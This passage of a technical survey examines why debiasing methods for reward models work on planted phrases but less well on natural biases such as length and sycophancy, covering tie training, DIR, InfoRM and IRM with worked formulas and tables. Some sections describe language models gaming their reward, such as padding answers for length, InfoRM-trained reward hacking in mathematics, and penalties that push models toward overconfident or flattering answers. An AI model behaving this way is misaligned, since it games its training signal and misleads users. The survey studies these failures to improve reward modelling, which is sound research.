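A small linear example shows why this matters. Among the chosen answers, quality follows a bell curve, length has a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model has only a noisy reading of quality, which equals the true quality plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The model's task is to pick the better of two of these answers drawn at random.

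| How the score treats the feature | Correct picks when the feature is length | Correct picks when it is a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it the most useful weight | 78.5% | 75.0% |
| Gives it no weight | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Has no correlation with it | 66.7% | 75.0% |

For length, the most useful score is 0.39 times the model's reading of quality plus 0.37 times the length, so length helps almost as much as the reading. Dropping the length term would still leave the score correlated with length, because the reading rises with length, as quality does. To remove all of the correlation, the model has to subtract 0.6 times the length from the reading.

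Suppose someone asks how to treat a wasp sting. Answer A explains the treatment and lists the signs of a severe allergic reaction, and answer B only explains the treatment. A has a reading of 1.0 and is 1.5 standard deviations longer than average. B has a reading of 0.5 and is of average length. If the score gives length no weight, A wins by 1.0 to 0.5. If the score has no correlation with length, B wins because A drops to 0.1 and B stays at 0.5, and the user doesn't see the signs of a severe reaction.

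Most people would want a debiased model to give length no weight, so that padding an answer doesn't change its score. A score uncorrelated with length, by contrast, also penalises answers for being thorough. When the feature is a randomly planted phrase, both kinds of score rank answers identically within each label, so a planted test can't show which kind a method produces. Causal reward modelling and format decoupling both penalise a statistical relationship between the score and the feature, so the difference could matter a lot for them.

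Even giving length no weight lowers accuracy in the example, from 78.5% to 75.0%. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a similar trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on new data from the same source. In a simulation for *Selective Tie Learning*, reducing the reliance lowered accuracy on such data from 86.0% to 84.2%. The loss is usually worth accepting, because optimisation breaks the correlation. Once a language model is rewarded for length, it can add words without adding content, and length stops being a sign of quality.

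### Two routes to a spurious reward

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out when training gives a spurious feature any reward. They analyse DPO, but the result also covers reward models, because the two losses have the same form when the score is a weighted sum of features. They compute a gap for each feature, which is its value in the chosen answer minus its value in the rejected answer.

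At the start of training, each update changes a feature's weight in proportion to its average gap. If the chosen answers are longer on average, the model begins to reward length with the very first update. Later the weights interact, and they settle where the updates cancel out. With one feature for quality and one spurious feature, the weight on the spurious feature ends up proportional to

M_f − M_q × C / V_q.

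Here M_f and M_q are the average gaps in the spurious feature and in quality, V_q is the variance of the quality gap, and C is the covariance between the two gaps. The subtracted term is the feature gap expected from the quality gap. The reward model therefore rewards the feature when the chosen answers have more of it than their quality explains. The formula is an approximation that works best when score differences are below about 1.

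Moya and colleagues describe two routes to reliance. Through the mean, the feature predicts the winner directly. Through leakage, it correlates with real quality and picks up some of the reward that quality should get. (They measure leakage by the average product of the two gaps, which isn't zero even for a random plant. Using the covariance instead makes the routes easier to tell apart.)

A randomly placed phrase has no covariance with quality, so only its average gap matters. With full coverage and a direction rate of 80%, that gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In a balanced plant, the average gap is zero, and so is the reward for the phrase.

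Length can take both routes. Suppose the average quality gap is 1, its variance is 1 and its covariance with the length gap is 0.6. Chosen answers would then be expected to be 0.6 longer. If they are 1.0 longer, perhaps because annotators like long answers, the excess is 0.4 and the model rewards length. If they are exactly 0.6 longer, the model neither rewards nor penalises it. If a developer balances the data so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, the excess is −0.6 and the model learns to penalise length. This may partly explain why Fein and colleagues found newer reward models, trained on data curated against verbosity, that preferred concise answers too strongly.

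Length can get a bonus even if annotators judge only quality. In that case the chosen answers are exactly 0.6 longer. If the model's measure of quality contains an error as large as the signal, the variance doubles to 2 and the other numbers don't change. The expected gap in length falls to 0.3, so the actual gap exceeds it by 0.3. Length then gets a bonus because it provides some of the information about quality that the model's measure misses.

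Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is nonzero in almost every case where either route is open. The exceptions are cases where the two contributions cancel exactly, including an important one in which annotators judge only quality and the model measures quality perfectly. One of their simulations came close to this case, with labels that depended only on the quality features, which were available to the model. The weight on the spurious features overshot early in training and then drifted down, but it was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score differences that had grown too large for the approximation.

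Leakage is a reason to expect planted and natural features to respond differently as reward models improve. A model that estimates quality more accurately has less need to use length as a proxy for it, so the part of its length bias that comes from leakage should shrink. But the best bonus for a randomly planted phrase stays at ln(d / (1 − d)), where d is the direction rate, no matter how accurately the model estimates quality. A debiasing method that works by improving those estimates could therefore reduce natural biases yet appear ineffective in a test with planted features.

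### Training on ties

Training on ties weakens both routes. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, with one labeled as chosen at random. The feature therefore predicts neither quality nor the label. If the model gives both answers the same score, its average loss on a tie is 0.69. If it gives one answer a bonus of 1.39 for the feature, the average loss rises to 0.92, so training reduces the bonus.

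How far it falls depends on how many ties there are and how much their answers differ. In the simplest version of the theory, Moya and colleagues show that the share of the spurious weight that remains is at most

(1 − t) × v / ((1 − t) × v + t × u),

where t is the share of ties in the training data, v is the variance of the feature's gap in ordinary pairs and u is its variance in ties. With 30% ties that vary as much as ordinary pairs, up to 70% of the weight can remain. If the ties have five times the variance, the limit falls to 32%. It never reaches zero as long as the data include ordinary pairs.

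They tested this on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 5,000 pairs of invented hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other fields, such as building age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but were correlated with it in the training data, so better hotels also looked newer and grander. The ties made up 30% of the data. In strong-contrast ties, one hotel, chosen at random, got the most attractive values in the irrelevant fields and the other got the least attractive. In weak ties, these fields followed any small difference in quality that remained.

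| Training data | Fields follow quality | Fields unrelated to quality | Fields reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With weak ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| With strong-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Strong-contrast ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 22.5 points at no cost on ordinary ones. (The 74.00% can't be quite right. The paper also gives accuracy separately for pairs in which the first or the second hotel was better, and both figures are higher than 74%.)

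A model that ignored the fields would do equally well in all three columns. With strong-contrast ties, the model did worst when the fields were unrelated to quality. This is odd because reversed fields should mislead it more than random ones. The reason may be that these ties always changed all the fields in the same direction. Such ties penalise a reward for attractive fields as a whole, but they don't penalise a bonus for large lobbies combined with an equal penalty for new buildings, because the two cancel when the fields change together. When the fields vary separately, the bonus and penalty add noise. If so, ties remove only the model's reliance on the particular combination of features that they vary.

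The mechanism also worked in a small neural network whose inputs mixed quality and spurious features together. Without ties, its accuracy on reversed pairs was about 25%, and increasing the training data to 128,000 pairs didn't help. Replacing a quarter of the data with ties raised accuracy to about 70%.

*Selective Tie Learning* has one planted task for each route. The plant in its hotel task has leakage, because all seven irrelevant fields followed a hotel's quality 85% of the time, so a bigger difference in quality usually came with a bigger difference in the fields. The plant in its emoji task worked through the mean, because the safe answer got more emojis in 97.5% of pairs, however much safer it was. With 500 ties selected for large score differences, accuracy on reversed hotel pairs was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. Accuracy in the emoji task stayed below 70% with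 either set.

Leakage evidently didn't stop the ties from working. The comparison can't show that leakage is easier to handle, because judging safety is probably harder for such a small model than comparing hotels. The experimenters also knew exactly which fields to change and could change them without affecting quality.

For natural features, finding equally good answers is the hard part. Padding an answer with repetition makes an easy tie, but deciding whether an extra paragraph of caveats is padding takes the judgement that the reward model lacks. In linear simulations by Moya and colleagues, ties still worked when their answers differed slightly in quality, as long as they differed much more in the spurious features. Participants in a discussion under the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* agree that if careful reviewers match the answers, ties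 can reduce reliance on cues that fool a hasty reader, but not on cues that fool the reviewers too.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses ties already in a dataset. Yamamoto and Kawahara teach a language model new facts using pairs in which a reference answer is chosen and the model's own answer is rejected. A judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as factually correct, so those pairs differed only in style. Instead of labelling these pairs at random, they reverse the labels and weight the pairs so that the style differences cancel. For example, with two pairs that differ in facts and three that differ only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, and the total push towards the reference style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This version improved the model's accuracy, while ordinary DPO didn't.

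The cancellation corrects for the average difference in style but not for leakage. The proof assumes that this difference is the same in every pair, so style can't vary with quality. That is roughly true of reference answers written to one template, but much less plausible for length in ordinary preference data, where cancelling the average gap could leave the model with a penalty on length.

### When the data can't settle the question

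Some features cannot be separated from quality, whatever the method does with the original pairs. The clearest case is the perfect correlation that Liu and colleagues analyse. Suppose length is always exactly twice quality. Then a reward of 3 × quality equals a reward of quality + length on every training answer. The two differ only on new kinds of answers, such as one with a quality of 0 and a length of 2, where the first reward is 0 and the second is 2.

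Perfect correlation between features is rare, but strong correlation also makes their effects hard to estimate separately. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the data needed to estimate their coefficients to a given precision by 1 / (1 − ρ²). That factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, 5.3 at 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. A randomly planted feature avoids this problem because its correlation with quality is zero within each label.

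A random plant would create a related problem if it put the phrase in every chosen answer and no rejected one, because the model could then fit all the labels without using quality. None of the published phrase tests goes that far. With an 80/20 plant, the phrase points to the wrong answer in a fifth of the pairs. When Liu and colleagues added their phrase to a tenth of the chosen answers, the model could still learn about quality from the other 90% of pairs.

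Ng and colleagues prove that a method given a label for the spurious feature can recover everything in the text that is independent of that label, provided that the label has a strong enough effect on the rest. If the label is length, thoroughness depends on it, so the theory treats thoroughness as part of the bias and does not guarantee that the method will keep it. A planted phrase causes a milder version of this problem because it appears mostly in chosen answers, which are better on average. Comparing only answers with the same label solves the problem for the phrase but not for length.

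The other result covers unknown spurious features and relies on differences between annotators. Suppose one annotator rewards accuracy, clarity and length, and another rewards accuracy, clarity and lists. The method keeps accuracy and clarity, which both annotators reward, and discards length and lists. If both annotators reward length, the method keeps it as well, and no one could tell from the data that this is a mistake. If one of them doesn't reward clarity, the method discards clarity.

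Natural biases can easily have this problem. Many people like long answers, so a preference for length may be close to universal among annotators. The extreme case is a dataset labelled by a single AI model, such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. With only one annotator, every feature that affects the labels is shared, so under the theory any preference for bold text in those labels would count as part of quality.

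Methods that rely on differences between annotators have the same problem with a phrase planted in every annotator's pairs, but the published phrase tests don't include any such methods.

### How easily the model can read a feature

Two equally predictive features can affect training differently if one is easier for the model to detect in the text. Bombari and Mondelli note that researchers often attribute shortcuts to the simplicity of spurious features and to a tendency of large networks to learn simple patterns. Moya and colleagues also cite work in which models learn easier features first.

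Suppose the score is linear and the model's internal state encodes a feature with strength k. Each early update changes the feature's weight in proportion to k times the feature's average gap. The feature contributes k times its weight to the score, so its contribution grows in proportion to k² times the gap. For example, if a planted phrase has a strength of 3 and an average gap of 0.2, its contribution grows at a rate of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. A sign of quality with a strength of 1 and an average gap of 0.6 grows at a rate of 0.6, a third as fast as the phrase, even though it is three times as predictive.

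A feature's strength wouldn't matter with unlimited training, because the model could compensate for a faint feature with a larger weight. But reward models usually train for only one pass over the data, so a stronger feature's early advantage can last. An easy feature can also slow learning about quality, because once the phrase leads the model to score the chosen answer well above the rejected one, that pair produces only small updates.

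A fixed phrase in a fixed place is about as easy to detect as a feature can be. Length is presumably fairly easy too. Sycophancy is harder, because the model has to find the user's opinion, determine that it is wrong and check whether the answer agrees with it. A reward model may therefore learn a planted phrase faster than an equally predictive form of sycophancy. The phrase is probably also easier to detect for the classifiers that some debiasing methods train to spot the feature.

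Planted features may also be more predictive than natural ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a 65.5% preference for lists among annotators, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.64. The usual 70/30 and 80/20 plants correspond to larger bonuses of 0.85 and 1.39.

### Plants that would reproduce the hard cases

Experimenters could plant a phrase with leakage by inserting it according to quality scores, such as those in UltraFeedback, instead of the label. Suppose the closing line "Let me know if you have questions" appears in 10% of the lowest-scoring answers, rising steadily to 90% of the highest-scoring ones. Even among chosen answers, the line would correlate with higher scores, as length often does. It would still deserve no reward, and the experimenters could still delete it to measure the bonus the reward model gives it. On answers without the line, a method that only stopped rewarding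 it should come close to the clean control's accuracy, while a method that removed everything correlated with it should do worse.

Researchers could create a perfect correlation by adding one emoji for every point in an answer's score. No method could learn from the resulting answer pairs alone that emojis don't matter. If one seemed to succeed, it would have to rely on an outside assumption, such as that emojis never matter. RRM might succeed legitimately, because it adds ties between off-topic answers with different numbers of emojis.

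Testing the theory about annotators requires a dataset that records who labelled each pair. The experimenters could plant the phrase in the pairs of half the annotators, then three quarters, then all of them. A method based on the theory should remove the phrase in the first two cases and keep it in the last. If it also removed the phrase in the last case, it would be relying on something other than differences between annotators.

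A feature can also be easy for experimenters to control but hard for a model to detect. One example is an even number of sentences, which experimenters could usually produce by splitting one sentence in two. A reward model might not learn this feature at all, so they would first have to check that an ordinary reward model rewards it. A feature closer to sycophancy would be agreement with an opinion in the prompt, with the agreement worded differently each time and placed anywhere in the answer. The opinion should be irrelevant to the question, such as the user's favourite season in a prompt about fixing a bicycle chain, to keep agreement separate from quality.

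## How natural reward model biases respond to debiasing

Until researchers run tests like these, the best evidence on the harder cases comes from biases that arise naturally in reward models. Debiasing methods reduce these biases, but often much less than they reduce planted ones. Some corrections also overshoot, or worsen an aspect of the answers that the researchers weren't trying to change.

### Length and a planted phrase in the same model

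DIR brought the preference for planted bold text and lists close to neutral, but it had a much smaller effect on length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* tested the effect on length by training on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, and giving DIR a label for which answer in each pair was longer. On RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 for an ordinary model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of all the methods compared. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with length, which fell from 28% to 22%.

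These results aren't directly comparable, because longer answers may sometimes deserve higher scores. The modest change also affected the answers produced after reinforcement learning. With DIR's reward model, they averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline, and a judge model preferred DIR's answers 54.3% of the time.

The experiment in the DIR study that penalized both the planted phrase and length allows a fairer comparison, because it measures both kinds of bias in the same model and unit. At 80% coverage and a 70% direction rate, moving the phrase to the rejected answers lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.7 points and the debiased model's by 1.5.

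RM-Bench tests for bias toward natural style with Easy pairs, in which the better answer has the more elaborate style, and Hard pairs, in which the worse answer does. The ordinary model got 88.8% of the Easy pairs right and 37.6% of the Hard ones, a gap of 51.2 points. Debiasing reduced the gap only to 43.4 points. The same training run removed over three quarters of the loss due to the phrase, but only about 15% of the gap due to style.

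The remaining gap can't be entirely justified, because the debiased model got only 45.2% of the Hard pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Part of the gap may come from formatting, which neither penalty covered. The length label also records only which answer is longer, not by how much, whereas a yes-or-no label captures everything about a fixed phrase.

### A different winner on natural biases

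Wang and colleagues also tested causal reward modelling on length bias, using the Alpaca preference data without planting a spurious feature. They ranked 50 answers per prompt with reward models trained at different penalty weights, and higher weights moved shorter answers up the ranking. After reinforcement learning, both versions of the method generally won more comparisons than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty. The results are shown in charts without a neutral point, so we can't tell how much of the length bias the method removed.

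Their discrimination experiment has clearer numbers. They selected 35,567 conversations that mention demographic groups, sorted the groups into 60 bins and penalised differences in score between the bins. They then asked the trained language models for decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. From the answers, they estimated the effects of gender, race and age, where zero means no effect.

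The average effect was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. The conditional penalty had done far better on the planted phrase, so someone who used the planted test to choose between the two would have picked the one that did worse on discrimination.

The averages also don't show that one bias got worse. In questions that only implied a person's group, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty, while the effect of age fell from 0.261 to 0.060. A single planted phrase has no subgroups, so a test that uses one can't detect when a method reduces one part of a bias but increases another.

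### Biases that the preference labels don't explain

The ordinary reward model in the DIR study gave longer answers higher scores, even though the chosen answers in its Skywork training data were on average about 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones. The chosen texts averaged 622.86 tokens and the rejected ones 707.24, counting the prompt, which both answers in a pair share.

The DIR researchers conclude that Bradley-Terry training is prone to picking up simple patterns like "longer is better". That doesn't quite explain the bias, because nothing in the loss favours length, and a length gap in this direction would normally teach a model to penalise length. The bias more likely came from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had already been trained to be a helpful assistant, so its internal state may have linked length with quality before reward training began.

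Two other explanations are possible. A few very long rejected answers could make the chosen answers shorter on average than the rejected ones, even if the chosen answer were longer in most pairs. Or the correlation might come from differences between prompts, since Bradley-Terry training never compares answers to different prompts. Bharadwaj and colleagues provide some evidence against the second explanation. They tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork data, along with three commercial models used as judges. Given two versions of an answer to the same prompt, the models overall preferred the padded version to the original in 60.1% of cases.

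If a natural bias comes from the starting model, it can exist without a matching correlation in the preference data. Planted biases always have such a correlation, because experimenters create them by adding one. Rebalancing the training data therefore removes the cause of a planted bias. But equalising the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in Skywork would remove a correlation that favours brevity, and the model's preference for length might get stronger.

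### Many signals from one source

Spurious signals can also come from how a dataset is made, even when nobody's taste is involved. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) studies an inexpensive method in which a larger language model writes every chosen answer and a smaller one writes every rejected answer. The larger model usually writes better answers, but any other consistent difference between the two models' answers also predicts the label.

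They derive how well a single habit predicts it. If the larger model shows the habit in a share p of its answers and the smaller one in a share q, a guess based on the habit alone is right with probability

1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

Suppose the larger model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A guess about which model wrote an answer, based only on headings, is then right 70% of the time. This is equivalent to planting headings with separate draws, at 58% coverage and an 84% direction rate, and the optimal bonus is ln(0.49/0.09) = 1.69. The unintended correlation is therefore stronger than an exclusive 80/20 plant.

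The natural signal, unlike a planted feature, consists of many habits at once. Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, from answers to school mathematics problems. The classifier ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. Length wasn't one of the features, so removing length bias perfectly would leave the labels for the second pair just as easy to predict.

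The habits can also vary by topic. Suppose the larger model uses bold in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of coding answers, while the smaller one does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and coding answers, bold is equally common in both models' answers overall, so a developer who compared only the overall rates would see no difference. Within each topic, bold still predicts the label 80% of the time, and a language model can easily distinguish mathematics from code. Planting a phrase at the same rate in every topic doesn't test whether debiasing removes a bias that depends on topic.

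The training results fit this account. Models trained on single-pair data learned to favour the chosen answers about 27% more reliably than those trained on data from many models, but they improved less on benchmarks. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average from the original data, which came from many models and a judge, and lost 0.1 from the single-pair versions. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved the average gain for three of the four models tested, but the gain was still well below that with a judge.

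These experiments used DPO, so there was no separate reward model. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting habits to see whether performance recovered. They considered removal impractical because the relevant habits vary by topic and nobody can list them in advance.

### InfoRM in dialogue and in mathematics

InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's internal state, lost only 4.0 points in dialogue because of the planted phrase, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also tested InfoRM on mathematics, without planting anything. The table gives each reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two solutions, then the share of problems that the language model solved after reinforcement learning.

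| Reward model | Picking the better solution | Problems solved, same datasets | Problems solved, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | n/a | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary model | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM was nearly as accurate as the ordinary reward model at comparing solutions, but training on its scores made the language model much worse than it was before training. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward drifted far from the share of correct answers, which is reward hacking.

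The baseline reward models, including InfoRM, tended to give long mathematics solutions lower scores, though the cause is uncertain. A language model could therefore raise its reward by writing shorter solutions, whether or not they were correct.

The comparison suggests a gap between planted and natural biases but doesn't prove one, because the task, the training data and the starting model changed along with the bias. InfoRM wasn't a poor reward model in general, since it probably helped in dialogue. There, a judge preferred answers from the model trained with CausalRM to those from the model trained with the ordinary reward model by 54.8% to 12.1%, with the rest tied. The margin over the InfoRM-trained model was smaller, at 45.5% to 16.9%. Still, a developer who had seen only the planted dialogue test would have had no warning about mathematics.

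### Training against five named biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct five natural biases: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the original chosen answer. In planting terms, this is a reversed plant with a direction rate of 0%, used to correct a bias.

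On 100 pairs per feature, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three people 39.4% of the time before debiasing training and 32.5% afterwards. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

The improvement was uneven. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These rises are small for 100 pairs, but they make sense given the method. Before training, the models already liked lists about as much as people did and liked sycophancy somewhat less. The new pairs always penalise the feature, so they pushed both preferences too low.

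Lists may deserve some reward, so developers could add some pairs that put the list in the chosen answer. Basing the proportion of these pairs on people's choices would give the training a natural stopping point.

Better preference labels alone might not solve the problem. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer had jargon, annotators chose it just 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a planted bonus of 0.18. A planted feature with such a weak correlation would probably have had little effect, yet jargon was one of the two features on which reward models disagreed with people most.

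### Corrections that overshoot

Some methods correct scores for length after training, without changing the reward model. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount from the score per character. Locally weighted regression is more flexible: it fits a curve of score against length across many answers and subtracts the curve. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares both with its own method on two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. Its method finds the neurons whose activity correlates most with five style features, including length and bold text, and fixes them at their median values. Each cell gives accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy pairs, then on its Hard pairs.

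| Correction | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.68%, 45.68% | 88.43%, 49.82% |
| Fixed length penalty | 84.00%, 51.25% | 82.39%, 59.55% |
| Locally weighted regression | 69.52%, 66.96% | 59.64%, 80.07% |
| Fixing neurons | 86.18%, 47.59% | 88.95%, 49.04% |

Locally weighted regression made GRM almost neutral, but it reversed the bias of FsfairX, which became much more accurate when the worse answer had the elaborate style. FsfairX's overall accuracy barely changed, from 71.33% before the correction to 71.28% after, so it did not show the reversal.

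Fixing the neurons avoided the reversal, mostly because it changed so little. On RewardBench, FsfairX was originally right on 95.1% of pairs in which the better answer was longer and 77.9% of those in which it was shorter. Afterwards, the figures were 95.3% and 78.0%. The method hardly reduced length bias, although Shinoda and colleagues present this as debiasing without a trade-off.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the same curve-fitting correction on five reward models and found another way it can mislead. On AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation ended up negative for all four leading reward models, and for three of them it was larger in absolute value than before.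 On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation within prompts ended up positive for all five models, and larger than before for the four leading ones.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One prompt has answers of 50 and 150 words, scoring 1.0 and 1.5. Another has answers of 250 and 350 words, scoring 4.0 and 4.5. Within each prompt, 100 extra words add 0.5 points. A straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 1.3 points per 100 words, because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting that line removes the pooled correlation, but the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points lower than the shorter one.

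Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation that matters to users is the one within prompts. When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores for best-of-N, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was lower than with uncorrected scores in two cases and higher in two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

A planted phrase would not reveal this mistake if experimenters insert it at the same rate for every prompt. Answers with and without the phrase then come from the same mix of prompts, so the pooled and within-prompt measurements agree, apart from chance differences, and the correction works as intended.

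### When another bias takes over

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a leading reward model, minus up to 8 points per 100 tokens. At the strongest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, which lowers the penalty by about 2.7 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

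Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether an answer was correct.

They call this bias substitution. Their explanation is that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The explanation is less certain, because the model may have dropped its hedges just to save tokens, and the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't favour confidence would help to separate these possibilities.

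Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour responses that tell people they did nothing wrong.

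They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such side effects. In their construction, an answer has three properties, which can be read as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, and a correction removes length. Let a be the correlation between length and confidence among the language model's answers before training, and b the correlation between length and quality. After training on the corrected scores instead of the original ones, the averages differ by

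−a/β for confidence and −b/β for quality,

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If longer answers tend to be better (b = 0.5), the correction lowers quality. If they tend to be worse (b = −0.5), it raises quality. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in both cases, so every score computed from them is the same too. (The proof counts any change in confidence as substitution, including a fall, which many developers would welcome.)

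The proposed remedy is to train or select with the corrected reward model, then measure quality and other features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works surveyed reports all the evidence this requires.

### Whether a planted test would have caught it

The formulas suggest that the usual planted test would have missed the side effects of removing the reward for length, which occur because length is correlated with other properties of an answer. A phrase that experimenters insert at random has no correlation with confidence or quality among the language model's answers, so a and b are both zero, and removing the reward for the phrase changes nothing else.

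In best-of-N selection, removing a reward model's preference for an opening phrase could still give its other preferences slightly more influence, so the selected answers might get longer or sound more confident. The published phrase tests would not have shown this because they didn't measure those features in the selected answers.

In the DIR study, penalizing a planted phrase may have partly undone the debiasing for length. With the phrase planted at 40% coverage, the penalty for length alone cut the correlation between score and length from 0.481 to 0.424. Adding the penalty for the phrase raised it to 0.445, undoing over a third of the reduction. At 80% coverage, it undid about a quarter. These differences are small and come from single training runs, but the researchers could see them only because they measured a natural bias alongside the planted one.

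A better test would plant two features that occur together and identify only one of them to the debiasing method. Suppose every answer that opens with "Here is my reply" also ends with "Let me know if you have questions", and the pair has an exclusive 80/20 plant. The best total bonus is 1.39, which an ordinary model might split evenly, at about 0.69 each. If a method removes only the bonus for the opening, further training can move the whole 1.39 to the closing line. Adding the opening phrase to rejected answers would then show no bias, but an answer with both phrases would keep its full bonus. DIR might pass this test, because the closing line reveals whether the opening is present and DIR is meant to remove that information in any form. The test would be harder for DIR if the phrases appeared together only 80% of the time.

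## Direct comparisons of artificial and natural shortcuts in classification

The DIR study is one of the few to measure a planted phrase and natural biases in the same reward model. Researchers in text and image classification, who call spurious features shortcuts, have compared artificial and natural ones more directly by testing the same method on data that ranges in steps from artificial to real. The method's advantage over ordinary training usually shrinks as the data becomes more realistic. This seems to be largely because ordinary training relies less on the shortcut in real data, not because natural shortcuts are harder to remove.

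### How invariant risk minimisation works

Many of these comparisons use invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method from 2019. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all the data, so it uses anything that predicts the label. IRM needs data divided into groups, called environments, in which the shortcut has different strengths. It looks for features for which the same predictor works best in every environment. A shortcut whose link with the label changes between environments fails this test because the best weight to give it changes too.

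The practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the loss in each environment:

λ × (slope of that environment's loss as all the model's scores are scaled up or down)².

If larger or smaller scores would fit one environment better, the slope isn't zero and the model pays the penalty.

The same formula works for preference pairs. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair has a planted phrase, the answers are otherwise equally good, and the direction rate is 70% in one environment and 90% in the other. The best bonus for the phrase is 0.85 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second. Ordinary training would give a bonus of 1.39, the best value for the combined data. At that bonus the slopes are 0.139 and −0.139, so with λ = 100 the penalties add up to 3.8. The bonus lowers the two losses by a total of only 0.39, so the total of losses and penalties is lower with a bonus close to zero, where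 scaling barely changes the losses.

If the direction rate were 80% in both environments, a bonus of 1.39 would be optimal in each, and IRM would keep all of it. Researchers can therefore use IRM without knowing what the shortcut is, but they have to find environments in which the shortcut varies. In most of the experiments below, the researchers built the environments from the shortcut itself, so these tests are closer to informed than blind.

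### From single letters to real sentences

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They began with invented data in which each "sentence" was a single letter, and the first implied the second if the letters matched. They flipped about a quarter of the training labels, then appended a letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

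Next they planted a shortcut in SNLI, a real dataset of about 549,000 sentence pairs. They started each second sentence with an arbitrary marker that matched the label 70% or 90% of the time, then trained BERT on the result. Finally they studied natural shortcuts. In SNLI, the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the label, for example because contradictions tend to contain "not". In MNLI, a similar dataset, pairs that share many words are more often labelled as implications. To build environments, they trained a model using only the shortcut, then mixed examples so that its prediction was correct 70% or 90% of the time.

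The table shows performance on test examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. The last row gives F1, a score that balances the classes, instead of accuracy.

| Shortcut | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Extra letter in invented data | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Planted marker in SNLI | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Natural wording in SNLI | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Natural word overlap in MNLI | 62.7 | 64.1 |

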